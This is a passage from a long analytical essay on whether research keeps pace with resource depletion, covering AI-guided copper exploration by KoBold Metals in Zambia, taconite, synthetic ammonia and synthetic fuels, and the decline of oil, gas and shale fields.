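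Drilling around known deposits has added more tonnes of copper to the world's known resources than new discoveries have. MinEx Consulting's *Are we finding enough copper and gold to meet our future needs?* (2025) counts 207 million tonnes of copper in new discoveries since 2010, less than the 272 million tonnes mined. Known resources still grew by 813 million tonnes after subtracting what was mined, mostly because companies found more copper at existing mines and old discoveries.

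### What KoBold Metals added at Mingomba

KoBold Metals, a Silicon Valley company founded in 2018 and backed by Bill Gates and others, is the best-known company using AI to search for ore. Its largest project is Mingomba, a deep copper deposit in northern Zambia. Fortune (2024) reported that KoBold had discovered a massive deposit there, and the company's *Breaking Ground at Mingomba* (2026) calls the project a "defining proof point" for its combination of AI and human expertise.

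Geologists knew about the deposit, then called the Lubambe Extension, well before KoBold arrived. Mining Weekly (2020) reported a resource of 135 million tonnes at 3.65 percent copper, counting only ore above 2 percent. According to an entry in the geological database PorterGeo, which an investor copied into the forum post *Refresher* (2024), drilling before 2019 had outlined 206 million tonnes, and four more holes in 2019 and 2020 added 41 million. KoBold gave the same total, 247 million tonnes, at an average grade of 3.64 percent when it announced its investment in December 2022, according to Engineering News' *Billionaire-backed KoBold Metals to invest in Zambia copper mine*.

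Mining Technology reported at the time that KoBold planned to use AI to process the drilling data and guide further exploration. The result so far may be a better picture of a known deposit. InvestMETS's *New investors take KoBold backing to $1b* quotes a 2024 Zambian government statement that the best 300 million tonnes of ore contain 3.8 percent copper and the best 100 million contain 8 percent. That would be about 11.4 million tonnes of copper, up from 9 million at the time of the purchase, with about 70 percent of it in the richest third of the ore. A miner could use that information to dig the richest part first.

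The government's figures are rough. They imply that the third-best 100 million tonnes have a higher average grade (1.8 percent) than the second-best (1.6 percent), though rounding could explain this. The government also has a financial interest in the project, because it controls ZCCM-IH, which owns 20 percent. ZCCM-IH said in June 2026 that a formal resource estimate was on schedule for the third quarter.

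Even a good estimate would not show how much the AI contributed. The partners had drilled 147 kilometres of holes by the end of March 2026, but KoBold discloses little technical information, according to InvestMETS. Outsiders can't tell which holes the partners chose using the models, or where geologists would have drilled without them. Ordinary methods seem to have been working well at this deposit already, since four holes added 41 million tonnes before KoBold's purchase.

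### Results from other AI-guided drilling

KoBold's work at Konkola West, also in Zambia, is closer to a search for a new deposit. Partial results from the first hole included 0.295 percent copper over about a metre, according to African Mining Market. That grade is well below the 0.85 percent that MinEx Consulting gives as the average for recent underground discoveries. KoBold has drilled a second hole past 1,340 metres, and White (2026) reports that the company has spent more than $4 million on the project.

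KoBold also had an agreement to explore Dumbwa, another Zambian target. The agreement ended without any field work by KoBold, according to *Midnight Sun to Retain 100% Interest in Dumbwa Target* (Midnight Sun Mining, 2025). Midnight Sun then drilled more than 200 holes and reported copper near the surface along 5.3 kilometres (Midnight Sun Mining, 2026). These reports are weak evidence that KoBold's models misjudged the target, because they come from the project's owner and companies drop such agreements for many reasons.

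At Majuba Hill in Nevada, the firm ExploreTech used AI to combine geological and geophysical data and identify a body of rock with high electrical resistance. Its model predicted that mineralisation would start 600 to 700 feet down, and the drill hit it within 50 feet of that range, according to the project company's chief executive in The Gold Report. However, the site had already been explored, and The Mining Record put the total drilling there at about 88,000 feet, including the holes in that programme. Mishra (2026) reported in *Copper One begins AI-designed drilling at Majuba Hill in Nevada* that another AI-designed hole was under way in June 2026, and Langford described its laboratory results as pending.

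One successful hole does not show how often AI-guided drilling succeeds. S&P Global calculates that from January 2021 to July 2026, 20 percent of copper holes in Australia, 27 percent in the United States and 33 percent in Argentina gave significant results. To show that AI does better, a company would have to publish the results of every hole it drilled based on its models' predictions, including the failures, and compare them with results from other holes in similar ground.

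A lack of big new finds would also prove little at this stage. KoBold spends around $100 million a year on exploration, according to InvestMETS. At the industry's average cost, that pays for one significant discovery every five years. If discoveries happen at random, a company with that budget has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing in five years. Even if AI doubled its rate of discovery, the chance would still be 14 percent. The record therefore doesn't show whether AI makes exploration much more productive or hardly makes a difference.

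### From discovery to first copper

Copper mines take an average of 17.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global's latest estimate. The average presumably covers only deposits that companies developed, and most deposits take longer. Of the 263 major discoveries since 1990, 165 have yet to produce any copper, and 135 of those still lack a completed feasibility study, a detailed assessment of whether a mine would be profitable. MinEx Consulting estimates that less than 15 percent of copper deposits become mines within 20 years.

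AI could speed up the analysis done in those years. It could interpret each round of drilling before the next one starts, update the resource estimate, compare mine designs and draft much of a feasibility study. It could also help with the backlog. MinEx Consulting names poor economics as one of the main obstacles, and a cheaper design might make some of those deposits worth mining. But a feasibility study relies on test drilling and groundwater measurements, which take time however fast the analysis is.

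In October 2020, before KoBold bought in, Mingomba's owners expected to spend another two years on studies, design and approvals, start construction in 2023, and produce copper around 2028. Even if software had finished the studies instantly and the government had approved them immediately, about five years of construction would have remained.

KoBold's own schedule is similar. Its Africa chief said in March 2026 that the company was still applying for permits and expected to start sinking shafts in early 2027 (*KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project*). The ore is about 1,700 metres down, in an area with some of the world's wettest underground mines, and the mine will cost more than $2.3 billion (Hill, 2026, *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine*). The company broke ground before finishing its engineering studies, which saves time but risks changes to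 the design.

KoBold Metals contrasts its timeline with the more than 15 years that similar projects usually take, but it counts from 2022, when the resource was already large and well known. Starting copper production in the early 2030s would also be later than the previous owners' target of 2028, although the new mine would be nearly twice as big, producing around 300,000 tonnes a year instead of 160,000.

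The company's plans have changed too. Its chief executive once said that it would not operate a mine "ever", according to *Gates, Bezos-backed KoBold Metals to build copper-cobalt mine in Zambia*. By its latest funding round, he planned to spend about 40 percent of the new money on turning projects into mines. MinEx Consulting argues that the limit on copper supply over the next decade is building mines, and that the lack of discoveries will start to matter in 10 to 20 years. At the average pace of development, a deposit that an AI system finds in 2027 would produce its first copper around 2044.

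### Replacing a mine or adding one

Finding a new deposit counts as maintenance if it only replaces a depleted mine, and as widening the frontier if it lowers the world price of copper or adds to world output. Mingomba's planned output is a little over 1 percent of what the world's mines produce. At full production, the mine would take nearly eight months to make up for the drop in Chile's output in the first five months of 2026.

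By tonnage, most exploration since 2010 looks frontier-widening. Explorers added roughly 1,085 million tonnes of copper to known resources, and about a quarter of that replaced the 272 million tonnes that miners took out. But MinEx Consulting puts the average grade of new open-pit discoveries at 0.41 percent, compared with Chile's 2024 average of 0.62 percent. At a recovery rate of 90 percent, producing a tonne of copper takes about 271 tonnes of ore at the lower grade and 179 at the higher one. Replacing a Chilean mine of average grade with a typical new pit would therefore mean handling about 50 percent more ore for the same copper, and engineers would have to offset that too.

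It would take about 31 tonnes of Mingomba's 3.64 percent ore to produce a tonne of copper. A few more deposits like it could lower the price, if the cost of deep shafts and constant pumping doesn't cancel out the savings from richer ore. The effect would also depend on how many old mines had closed by then and on world demand, neither of which geologists can know when they choose where to drill.

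## Iron ore, nitrogen and synthetic fuel: three attempts to get past a shortage

A copper company whose ore is getting poorer can dig more rock, or look for another deposit or a substitute. Twentieth-century researchers looked for substitutes for rich iron ore, Chilean nitrate and crude oil. Two of the efforts worked, and the substitute for rich iron ore was a better material for steelmakers than the ore it replaced.

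### Taconite and the end of the rich Mesabi ore

By the end of the Second World War, the Mesabi Range in northern Minnesota had supplied two thirds of all the iron ore ever mined in the United States. Its best ore was about half iron, and companies could ship it straight to the steelworks. Wartime demand depleted it quickly. Leary and Kusler (1975) report in *Capital and Labor Requirements for Iron Ore Mining and Beneficiating*, a study for the US Bureau of Mines, that the range yielded 40 percent as much ore between 1940 and 1946 as it had in the 47 years before. Forecasters expected the rich ore around Lake Superior to last another 12 to 20 years.

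The range also held billions of tons of taconite, a flint-like rock that is only about 30 percent iron. Engineers already knew how to raise the iron content of such rock, but not how to do it profitably. Duluth Seaway Port Authority's *The Taconite Breakthrough* (2020) describes how Thomas Edison spent most of the 1890s separating low-grade ore with electromagnets in New Jersey but could not compete with rich natural ore. In 1917 and 1918 a group of investors built a trial plant in Minnesota that raised taconite from 32 to 62 percent iron, again at too high a cost. The first commercial plant shipped its product in 1922 and closed in 1924, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Taconite Mining*.

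Edward W. Davis, a young mathematics professor at the University of Minnesota's school of mines, received his first piece of taconite from a dean in 1913. He broke it up and found that he could lift most of the fragments with a hand magnet. *Mr. Taconite*, an article from the university's Natural Resources Research Institute, says he went back to the state legislature every two years to ask for more money. He kept at it until he retired in 1955.

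In the process that came out of this work, crushers first break the blasted rock into gravel. Ball mills, rotating steel drums full of steel balls, grind the gravel into sand. Magnets then pull out the grains that contain magnetite, a magnetic iron mineral, and the plant throws the rest away. Many of those grains still have waste rock attached, so a second set of mills grinds them as fine as talcum powder and magnets separate the powder again.

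The powder is rich in iron but too fine for a blast furnace, where the draught would blow much of it out of the top. Workers mix it with a little bentonite clay, roll it into pellets in a rotating drum and bake them hard in a kiln. In 1972 the two biggest companies, Reserve and Erie, each mined more than 30 million tons of rock to make a little over 9 million tons of pellets.

A blast furnace is a tall shaft filled from the top with ore, limestone and coke, a fuel made from coal. Hot air enters at the bottom and burns the coke, which gives off carbon monoxide. As this gas rises, it strips the oxygen from the iron ore. Natural ore is a mixture of lumps and dust, so the gas rushes through the gaps between the lumps and barely touches the rest. Pellets are all about the same size, so the gas flows evenly around them. Reno and Brantley (1973) note in *Iron*, another Bureau of Mines study, that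 evenly sized material makes better use of the carbon monoxide.

Davis had expected that taconite would always be expensive to process, so he aimed for a product that would smelt faster and make cheaper iron than the ore it replaced. The mid-1950s *Time* article *Mining* put the gain in furnace output at up to 20 percent.

### What the pellets cost

Reserve's first plant cost $185 million and could make 3.8 million tons of pellets a year, or about $49 per ton of yearly capacity. Minnesota's existing iron mines produced 80 million tons in 1953 with equipment worth $70 million, or less than $1 per ton mined. The $70 million is a depreciated value, which makes the old mines look cheaper than they were, but the gap is still very large.

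The price of the iron rose much less. Ore from the Lake Superior district was worth $12.92 per ton of contained iron in 1953 and $20.44 in 1972, an increase of 58 percent. US consumer prices rose by about 57 percent over the same period, so the real price of the iron barely changed. Leary and Kusler attribute nearly all of the dollar increase to the premium buyers paid for the quality of pellets. Iron output per worker doubled between 1954 and 1972, even though the mines had to handle far more rock per ton of iron.

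Steel companies also saved on fuel. The best American furnaces needed just under 0.9 tons of coke per ton of iron in 1950, the same as in 1889, and about 0.6 tons in 1970. Part of this saving came from better furnaces and better operation rather than from pellets.

These prices are an imperfect market test because steelmakers owned most of the mines and were largely buying from themselves. Tax policy also helped. Minnesota voters approved a constitutional amendment on taconite taxes in 1964, and MinnPost's *A brief history of Minnesota's Mesabi Iron Range* (2020) describes several companies opening plants after it passed. Reserve also dumped its waste rock into Lake Superior until 1980, so its accounts left out a real cost.

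Imported ore was another way out of the shortage. After the war, steel companies searched abroad and found rich ore in Venezuela and Labrador, and net imports rose from 6 percent of US consumption in 1953 to 35 percent in 1959. Reno and Brantley write that the world's capacity to mine ordinary ore came to exceed its needs around 1960. Without Davis's work on taconite, American steelmakers would probably still have had enough iron, but Minnesota would have lost most of its mining industry.

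The historian Manuel goes further in *A Techno-Political-Economic-Legal-Environmental History of the Taconite Industry*. He argues that the warning about rapid depletion was essential to Davis's innovations, and that the rise of taconite then contributed to the decline of natural-ore mining. The Mesabi still had an estimated 287 million tons of natural ore in January 1967, after the 12 to 20 years had passed. That was only about three and a half years of output at the 1953 rate, so the forecasters were right that the ore was running out, but their dates were somewhat early.

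### Nitrogen from the air

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the wheat-eating countries faced hunger. The world was running out of new land for wheat, so farmers would have to grow more on each acre. That required nitrogen, and their main concentrated source was sodium nitrate from the deserts of northern Chile. Crookes calculated that raising the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would take another 12 million tons of nitrate a year, roughly ten times what the world was then using. The Chilean deposits could not have supplied that much for long.

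Air is 78 percent nitrogen, but its atoms are bound tightly in pairs that plants cannot use. Crookes called on chemists to find a way to capture it. Fritz Haber, a German chemist, showed in 1909 that he could make ammonia continuously from its elements:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The reaction gives off heat, so a low temperature favours ammonia but makes the reaction too slow to be useful. Raising the pressure also favours ammonia, because four molecules of gas become two. Haber therefore worked at nearly 200 atmospheres, with a catalyst to speed up the reaction and a loop that removed the ammonia and recycled the unreacted gas.

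Haber's catalyst was osmium, one of the rarest metals on Earth. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's group ran about 6,500 experiments on 2,500 materials and settled on iron with small amounts of other oxides. Carl Bosch led the engineering. Hot hydrogen made his steel reactors brittle until they burst, and he solved this with a soft iron lining inside a strong outer shell with small holes that let the leaking hydrogen escape. BASF opened its first plant at Oppau in 1913. The First World War then cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives as well as fertiliser, and the government helped finance a much larger plant at Leuna.

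The energy needed to make ammonia kept falling for decades. Early plants made their hydrogen from coke and used more than 100 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, while the best modern plants use natural gas and need less than 30. Chile supplied more than half of the world's nitrogen fertiliser just before the First World War but only around a tenth by the mid-1930s. Factories now make over 100 million tonnes of fertiliser nitrogen a year, more than 50 times the nitrogen in the extra nitrate that Crookes asked for. Average wheat yields are about four times the 12.7 bushels of his day, although better varieties and irrigation also contributed.

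The nitrate shortage never came back, but farmers now depend on energy instead. Ammonia production uses about 2 percent of the world's final energy, mostly fossil fuel, which supplies both the hydrogen and the heat. When gas prices soared in 2022, European producers shut down much of their ammonia capacity. Depletion of gas fields can therefore still raise the price of fertiliser, but ammonia can be made with hydrogen from any other source, whereas the Chilean nitrate deposits had no such substitute.

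### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and many forecasters expected them to keep climbing. In June 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help private companies make oil and gas from coal, tar sands and oil shale. (Oil shale is rock that yields oil only when heated, unlike the rock that companies later fractured to get shale oil.) Congress set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It initially provided about $20 billion and allowed for a total of up to $88 billion.

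The corporation relied mainly on loan guarantees and price guarantees. Under a price guarantee, the government pays the difference whenever the market price falls below an agreed level, so taxpayers carry the risk that oil gets cheaper.

Oil got much cheaper. American refiners paid about $35 a barrel for crude in 1981, $27 in 1985 and under $15 in 1986, the year Congress closed the corporation. By then the corporation had committed less than a tenth of its first $20 billion to a handful of projects. The best known was Union Oil's oil shale plant at Parachute Creek in Colorado, which was guaranteed more than $42 a barrel for its oil. The plant was designed to produce 10,000 barrels a day, 2 percent of the 1987 target, and ran below capacity until Union closed it in 1991.

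Some of the technology worked well. The Great Plains plant in North Dakota cost about $2 billion and began turning coal into pipeline gas in 1984. Its loan guarantee came from the Department of Energy, not the corporation. Its owners defaulted in 1985 as gas prices fell, and the government sold the plant in 1988 for $85 million and a share of future profits. The new owner kept it running for decades, which it could afford because it hadn't paid for construction.

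It is partly fair to defend the program as insurance, which can be worth buying even if the disaster never happens. But the program needed an oil price above $42 a barrel to break even, so it would have lost money even at the 1981 peak. Most of the planned spending was avoided only because the price fell before the corporation had spent the money.

In the 1920s Bosch's company, by then part of IG Farben, used its high-pressure methods to make gasoline from coal, partly because he expected oil to run short. The Leuna works started production in 1927, but after the Depression began and prospectors found the huge East Texas oil field in 1930, its gasoline cost several times as much as imports. A government price guarantee rescued the works in 1933. The engineers and much of the equipment were the same as for ammonia, so skill doesn't explain the different result. Ammonia competed with Chilean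 nitrate, a costly material from a single region, whereas synthetic gasoline competed with crude oil, which people kept finding in new places.

### How a maintenance share can change

Someone surveying Davis's laboratory in 1945 would have classed almost all of its work as maintenance research, because the aim was to keep Minnesota's iron mines going. By 1970 the same work had also widened the frontier by making blast furnaces more productive. Nitrogen research did so to a greater extent. The share of research classed as maintenance in a single year is therefore a poor guide to what that research will have achieved 25 years later, and that share can fall abruptly when a substitute arrives.

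It can also rise again as a substitute is depleted. Copper leaching gave Chile a couple of decades before the suitable ore ran down. Leary and Kusler expected American mines to use up so much magnetic taconite that they would need the nonmagnetic kind before 2000, which would have required new research.

Taconite and ammonia are a biased sample, though, because historians write about efforts that succeeded and failures that cost billions, and hardly anyone records a laboratory that gave up. Even in these two successes, some competing methods failed. Reno and Brantley list two other ways of binding fine iron ore, nodulizing and briquetting, that American companies had stopped using commercially by 1970. Norwegian engineers fixed nitrogen with electric arcs, and German engineers with calcium carbide, but the Haber-Bosch process displaced both methods.

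The successes were also slow, especially taconite. The first commercial pellet plant came in 1955, 42 years after Davis's first sample and more than 60 after Edison's experiments. The Minnesota Inventors Hall of Fame mentions a multimillion-dollar research grant, which is small next to the $485 million that Reserve and Erie spent on their first full-size plants. Ammonia was much faster, taking 15 years from Crookes's speech to the Oppau plant and only four from Haber's demonstration. Coal-based gasoline has been technically possible since the 1920s but still can't compete with crude oil without subsidies or unusual circumstances.

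Automated research would have shortened some of this work more than the rest. AI systems and robotic laboratories could plausibly have greatly sped up Mittasch's search through thousands of catalysts. They would have helped less with testing pellets, because mining companies had to ship more than 3 million tons from pilot plants to working blast furnaces before the first commercial plant opened. Engineers could already make a 62 percent iron product from taconite in 1918, but it stayed uneconomic until the rich ore began to run out, so research was not the obstacle for much of those 42 years.

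## Replacing lost output from oil and gas fields

Crude oil was cheaper than synthetic fuel, but no oil field produces at its peak rate for long. Fields already past their peak supplied about 80 percent of the world's oil and 90 percent of its natural gas in 2024, according to the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025). Companies have to keep drilling to replace the output these fields lose each year.

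### Why output falls

Oil sits under pressure in the tiny pores of underground rock. When a company drills a well, the pressure pushes the oil to the surface. Gas dissolved in the oil forms bubbles and expands, as in an opened bottle of soda, and water from the surrounding rock moves in behind the oil. As the field empties, the pressure falls and less oil reaches the wells. Water also breaks through into the wells, so each barrel of liquid contains less oil, and the company has to separate and dispose of the water. Gas fields also lose pressure, usually faster, because gas flows more easily than oil.

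Companies can slow a field's decline, or even reverse it for a while, by installing pumps, drilling extra wells between the old ones and injecting water to restore the pressure. Takula, a field off the coast of Angola, reached 120,000 barrels a day in 1987 and then declined. Its operator began injecting water in the early 1990s, and output climbed to 170,000. At the Weyburn-Midale fields in Canada, operators inject carbon dioxide from the Great Plains synthetic fuel plant to make the remaining oil flow more easily. Output rose from 18,000 barrels a day in 2000 to 30,000 in 2006. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, similar methods have slowed the decline but not reversed it. Output fell by about 7 percent a year from its peak to the mid-2000s, and by an average of about 5 percent a year from the peak to 2024.

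The observed decline rate is the average yearly fall in a field's output since its peak, with continued investment. The natural decline rate is how fast output would fall if the company kept running the field but stopped investing in it.

The IEA analysed production records from about 15,000 fields and found an average observed decline of 5.6 percent a year for conventional oil, which flows freely through the rock, and 6.8 percent for conventional gas. The largest oil fields decline by 2.7 percent a year and small ones by 11.6 percent. The Middle East, with its huge onshore fields, averages 1.8 percent, while Europe, which produces mostly offshore, averages 9.7 percent.

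Natural decline is much harder to measure, because companies almost never stop investing in a field that still makes money. The IEA estimates it by dividing the amount companies spend on existing fields in each region by a typical cost of developing a barrel there, then subtracting the resulting extra oil from actual output. This puts natural decline at around 8.5 percent a year for oil fields past their peak, about 3 percentage points above observed decline. If the true cost per barrel is higher than the IEA assumes, the spending added less oil and natural decline is slower than its estimate.

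A field that produces 100,000 barrels a day at its peak would produce about 56,000 after ten years at the observed decline rate, but only 41,000 at the natural rate.

The IEA estimates that if all investment stopped, world oil output would fall by 8 percent a year over the next decade, from 98 million barrels a day to 42 million by 2035. The estimate includes shale and fields that have not yet peaked.

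### What the 90 percent measures

Companies spend $500 billion a year replacing lost output, about 90 percent of their total investment in oil and gas production, which has averaged $550 billion a year since 2019, according to the IEA. The 90 percent is a share of investment, not research, and is easy to misread even as a measure of investment.

Suppose that output would fall by *d* percent a year without investment and that demand grows by *g* percent. Companies then need new capacity equal to *d* + *g* percent of current output, and *d* of that is replacement:

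replacement share = d ÷ (d + g)

Oil demand grew by close to 1 million barrels a day, or roughly 1 percent, per year between 2000 and 2024. With a natural decline rate of 8 percent, the formula gives 89 percent, almost exactly the IEA's figure.

Any slow-growing business whose equipment wears out will have a high replacement share. A delivery company whose vans last ten years replaces a tenth of them every year. If its fleet also grows by 1 percent a year, 91 percent of the vans it buys are replacements, even if vans are not getting harder to make.

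| Case | Yearly loss without investment (d) | Yearly growth (g) | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil at today's decline rate | 8% | 1% | 89% |
| Oil if the decline rate were 28 percent lower | 5.8% | 1% | 85% |
| Oil if demand grew four times as fast | 8% | 4% | 67% |
| The delivery vans | 10% | 1% | 91% |

The replacement share depends heavily on how fast demand is growing. In September 2025 the IEA expected oil demand to peak in 2029, while OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, expected it to keep rising until 2050, as Argus Media reported. If the IEA is right, the replacement share will reach 100 percent in the peak year, even if no field gets any harder to produce. After that, companies could leave some lost output unreplaced. In a scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C, oil demand falls to around 55 million barrels a day by 2035, and the industry needs no new conventional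 projects with long lead times. Evans (2025), in *IEA reiterates ‘no new oil and gas needed’*, stresses that this holds only if demand falls that fast.

The formula also assumes that a barrel of new capacity costs the same whether it replaces lost output or adds to the total. The IEA finds that developing new fields costs 50 to 150 percent more than maintaining or extending existing ones. If all growth came from new fields at twice the cost, and all replacement came from work on old ones, the replacement share would be 80 percent. In practice, companies also use new fields for replacement, so the effect is smaller.

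A better way to measure how much conditions have worsened is to compare today's replacement spending with what it would be if fields still declined as slowly as they did in the 1980s. The IEA estimates that it would be $360 billion a year, which is $140 billion less than today. That difference is 28 percent of replacement spending and about a quarter of all investment in oil and gas production, much less than the 90 percent of investment that goes to replacement as a whole.

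Depletion accounts for only part of the $140 billion. Fields decline faster now partly because the world gets more of its oil from shale and deep water. Companies moved into these partly because the easy fields were running down, but also because engineers had learned to produce that oil profitably. Companies also drain some conventional fields faster than they used to, to get their money back sooner, which makes output drop more steeply afterward.

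On the other hand, decline rates don't measure the cost of each replacement barrel, which depletion can also raise. The average conventional discovery held about 150 million barrels of oil and gas in the 1970s and has held about 40 million since 2010. Smaller finds spread the cost of wells, platforms and pipelines over fewer barrels. The $140 billion figure could therefore be too high or too low.

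### Research and the cost of finding oil and gas

Economists have mostly looked for the effect of research in the finding cost, which is what companies spend on exploration and development for each barrel they add to their reserves. Depletion raises this cost and better technology lowers it. Both build up steadily over time, so their effects are hard to separate. The economist Livernois concluded in 1988 that only their net effect could be estimated.

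In *Technological Change, Depletion and the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, a 1998 working paper that became a 2001 article in the *American Economic Review*, Cuddington and Moss tried to separate the effects of technological change and depletion by counting new technologies. They listed 205 that came into widespread use between 1947 and 1990, using trade journals and an earlier industry study to date each one. More than a third concerned drilling, such as longer-lasting drill bits. Others included three-dimensional seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map underground rock.

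They then fitted an equation to US data for 1967 to 1990. The version that worked best is roughly:

log(finding cost) = constant + *a* × log(reserves added this year) + *b* × log(all reserves added before) − *c* × (number of technologies in use)

The finding cost is adjusted for the prices of drilling and surveying. The weight *b* measures depletion, because companies that have already found a lot of gas have usually found the easiest gas. The weight *c* measures technology, and each additional technique lowers the cost by the same percentage. A version in which each new technique helps less than the one before fitted the gas data poorly.

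Depletion and technology both had clear effects on the cost of finding natural gas. The actual cost rose by 2.3 percent a year after inflation from 1970 to 1989. In a simulation with no new technology after 1973, it rose by 22.1 percent a year. At that rate, the cost would have grown more than fortyfold in 19 years, and companies would have given up on most of the gas long before then, but the simulation assumes that they kept finding as much as they really did. It is good evidence that technology mattered a great deal, but not a forecast of what the industry would have done without it.

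Gas became more expensive to find even with the new technology, so depletion raised the cost by a little more than the technology lowered it. Some of the savings came from technology developed in other industries, such as the remotely controlled underwater vehicles that oil companies adopted from marine engineering.

The results for oil were much weaker. Costs rose by 0.7 percent a year from 1969 to 1988, the same rate the model predicted without new technology. With new technology, it predicted a fall of 0.4 percent a year. The estimated effect of technology on oil was not statistically significant, and a single discovery, Prudhoe Bay, distorted the data so much that Cuddington and Moss had to give 1970 its own term in the equation. Their count also gives three-dimensional seismic surveys the same weight as a minor improvement to a drill.

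Fagan (1997), in *Resource Depletion and Technical Change*, found much larger effects for oil, using data from 27 large US producers for 1977 to 1994. By 1994 technical progress was cutting the average finding cost by 15 percent a year onshore and 18 percent offshore. Depletion raised it by an average of 7 percent a year onshore and 12 percent offshore. The onshore figures suggest that depletion offset just under half of the gain from technical progress. But technical progress sped up over the period, so depletion's share for the whole period was probably higher.

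Fagan also allowed for companies drilling their best prospects first, which lowers costs for a while without any new technology. The two studies cover different companies and years, and suggest that the answer for oil is sensitive to these choices.

Lindholt's study, described in the opening section, measures technology by cumulative research spending instead of a count of successful techniques. That total includes spending on failures and leaves out research that other industries funded. Technology and depletion both had statistically significant effects in all eight regions, but depletion generally had the larger effect in the last decade of the data, which ended in 2009.

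That decade also included a boom. In a US Energy Information Administration (EIA) table, *Finding Costs by Region for FRS Companies*, the three-year average worldwide finding cost for large energy companies rose 51 percent, from $11.38 a barrel in 2003–2005 to $17.23 in 2004–2006. The periods share two years, so the whole increase came from replacing 2003 with 2006. Geology does not worsen that quickly, but rigs and crews become expensive when demand for drilling is high, and reserve additions vary a lot from year to year. Lindholt tried to remove the effect of changing input prices, but that is hard to do completely for such a large boom, so the size of depletion's lead is uncertain.

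The IEA reports that the cost of finding a barrel of conventional oil or gas rose by around 50 percent between 2015 and 2024, because discoveries fell even faster than exploration spending. But the cost of developing a barrel has fallen by more than a third since 2017. Exploration takes only about a tenth of investment, so the fall in development costs has probably mattered more. The IEA attributes part of this fall to standard designs, better seismic data and digital tools. Companies have also favoured high-quality reservoirs that pay back quickly, which lowers the average cost without making any given field cheaper to develop.

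### How shale widened the frontier and raised the upkeep

The largest technical change, producing oil and gas from shale, came just after Lindholt's data end. Shale holds oil and gas in pores that barely connect, so an ordinary vertical well produces very little. Companies learned to drill down to the shale and then sideways through it for a mile or more. They then pump in water, sand and chemicals at high enough pressure to crack the rock. The sand keeps the cracks open so that the oil or gas can flow into the well.

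The research that combined horizontal drilling with fracturing widened the frontier on any definition. Neither technique was new in 2008, but together they opened up rock that had been nearly worthless. World output of shale gas rose from about 150 billion cubic metres in 2010 to 940 billion in 2024, nearly 90 percent of it in the United States. US oil production almost tripled in 15 years. Before the oil price crash of 2014, a typical US shale well needed an oil price of more than $90 a barrel to earn a reasonable return. By 2024 it needed about $50, even though companies had already used up some of the best land.

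Fracturing also raised the amount of drilling needed to keep output level. A fractured well drains only the rock close to it, so output starts high and drops quickly. Shale wells typically produce around 80 percent of their total output in the first two years, compared with less than 10 percent for conventional wells. If companies had completed no new wells after the end of 2025, US shale oil output would have fallen by about 3.5 million barrels a day, or 35 percent, within a year, and by another 18 percent the year after. More than three quarters of the 10,000 US shale oil wells that started up in 2025 only offset the decline of older wells.

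Without investment, the world would now lose about 5.5 million barrels a day of oil output each year, compared with about 4 million in 2010. The IEA attributes 650,000 barrels of the 1.5 million increase to shale and 200,000 to a larger share of deep-water oil and of the liquids that come up with natural gas. The other 650,000 is due to the world producing more oil. A successful new technology such as shale drilling can therefore increase maintenance spending for years, even though the research behind it was not maintenance research.

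### Better wells or better places to drill

Average output from a new shale well rose for years, partly because companies drilled in better places. Suppose wells at the centre of a formation produce 200 barrels a day and wells at its edge produce 100. A company that drills half its wells in each area averages 150. If the oil price falls and it drills only at the centre, the average rises by a third, to 200, with no change in the equipment or how the company uses it.

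*Spatial variability of tight oil well productivity and the impact of technology* (Montgomery and O'Sullivan, 2017) tried to separate the effect of technology from that of rock quality, mainly in North Dakota's Bakken formation. It used regression-kriging, which combines what the company did at each well with an estimate of the rock quality there, based on results from nearby wells. MIT Energy Initiative's *Predicting productivity* explains that the models then in use in the industry could not capture such local differences. If a model assumes the same rock quality across a county, gains from moving a few miles to better rock look like gains from technology. Montgomery and O'Sullivan concluded that people were probably overestimating the role of technology, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology (2017). Companies had moved their drilling to the best areas after the oil price fell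 in late 2014.

Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy noted that the criticism applied to the EIA's 2014 forecasting method, which used county-level estimates, and that the agency had since changed its method in a way that could reduce the problem. In *Unravelling the US Shale Productivity Gains*, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies accepted that the move to better areas was important but argued that it could not explain all of the gains. Companies now drill longer wells much faster, which supports this argument. According to the IEA, the horizontal distance that a rig drills in a day has tripled since 2010.

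Drilling the best rock first makes productivity look better now and worse later, when the company has to drill the poorer rock at the edges. The Chilean mines did the reverse during the copper boom, when high prices made poor ore worth processing and so lowered the average grade. In both industries, attributing the whole change in productivity to engineers gives the wrong size for their contribution, and may even give the wrong direction.

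### The Permian Basin in 2025 and 2026

The Permian Basin in west Texas and southeastern New Mexico is the largest US shale region, and by 2025 many people expected its output to peak. In May of that year Travis Stice, then stepping down as chief executive of the oil producer Diamondback Energy, told investors that US onshore oil production had probably peaked. Oil & Gas Journal's *‘We’re picking pennies up now’* (2025) reported that he blamed weak demand, growing supply from elsewhere and worsening geology. Permian output kept growing for at least a few more months. In December 2025 the EIA expected it to reach a record 6.76 million barrels a day, according to BOE Report (2025), which added that the record might never be broken because companies had already drilled most of the best land.

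Permian oil and gas output rose from the equivalent of 2.9 million barrels of oil a day in 2015 to 11.2 million in 2025, while the number of new horizontal wells has stayed around 6,000 a year since 2022 (EIA 2026). Each new well therefore has to produce much more than new wells used to.

Much of that increase comes from longer wells. Wells with a horizontal section shorter than 5,000 feet fell from 43 percent of those completed in 2015 to 4 percent in 2025, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA*. Wells longer than 15,000 feet, or nearly three miles, did not exist there before 2020 and now make up 15 percent. A three-mile well reaches as much rock as three one-mile wells but costs much less, because it needs only one vertical section, one drilling site and one set of surface equipment. Drilling longer wells does not by itself get more oil out of each foot of rock, though, and each longer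 well uses up more of a company's land. Output per well is therefore a poor measure of how well technology is offsetting depletion. Output per foot would be better, and cost per barrel better still.

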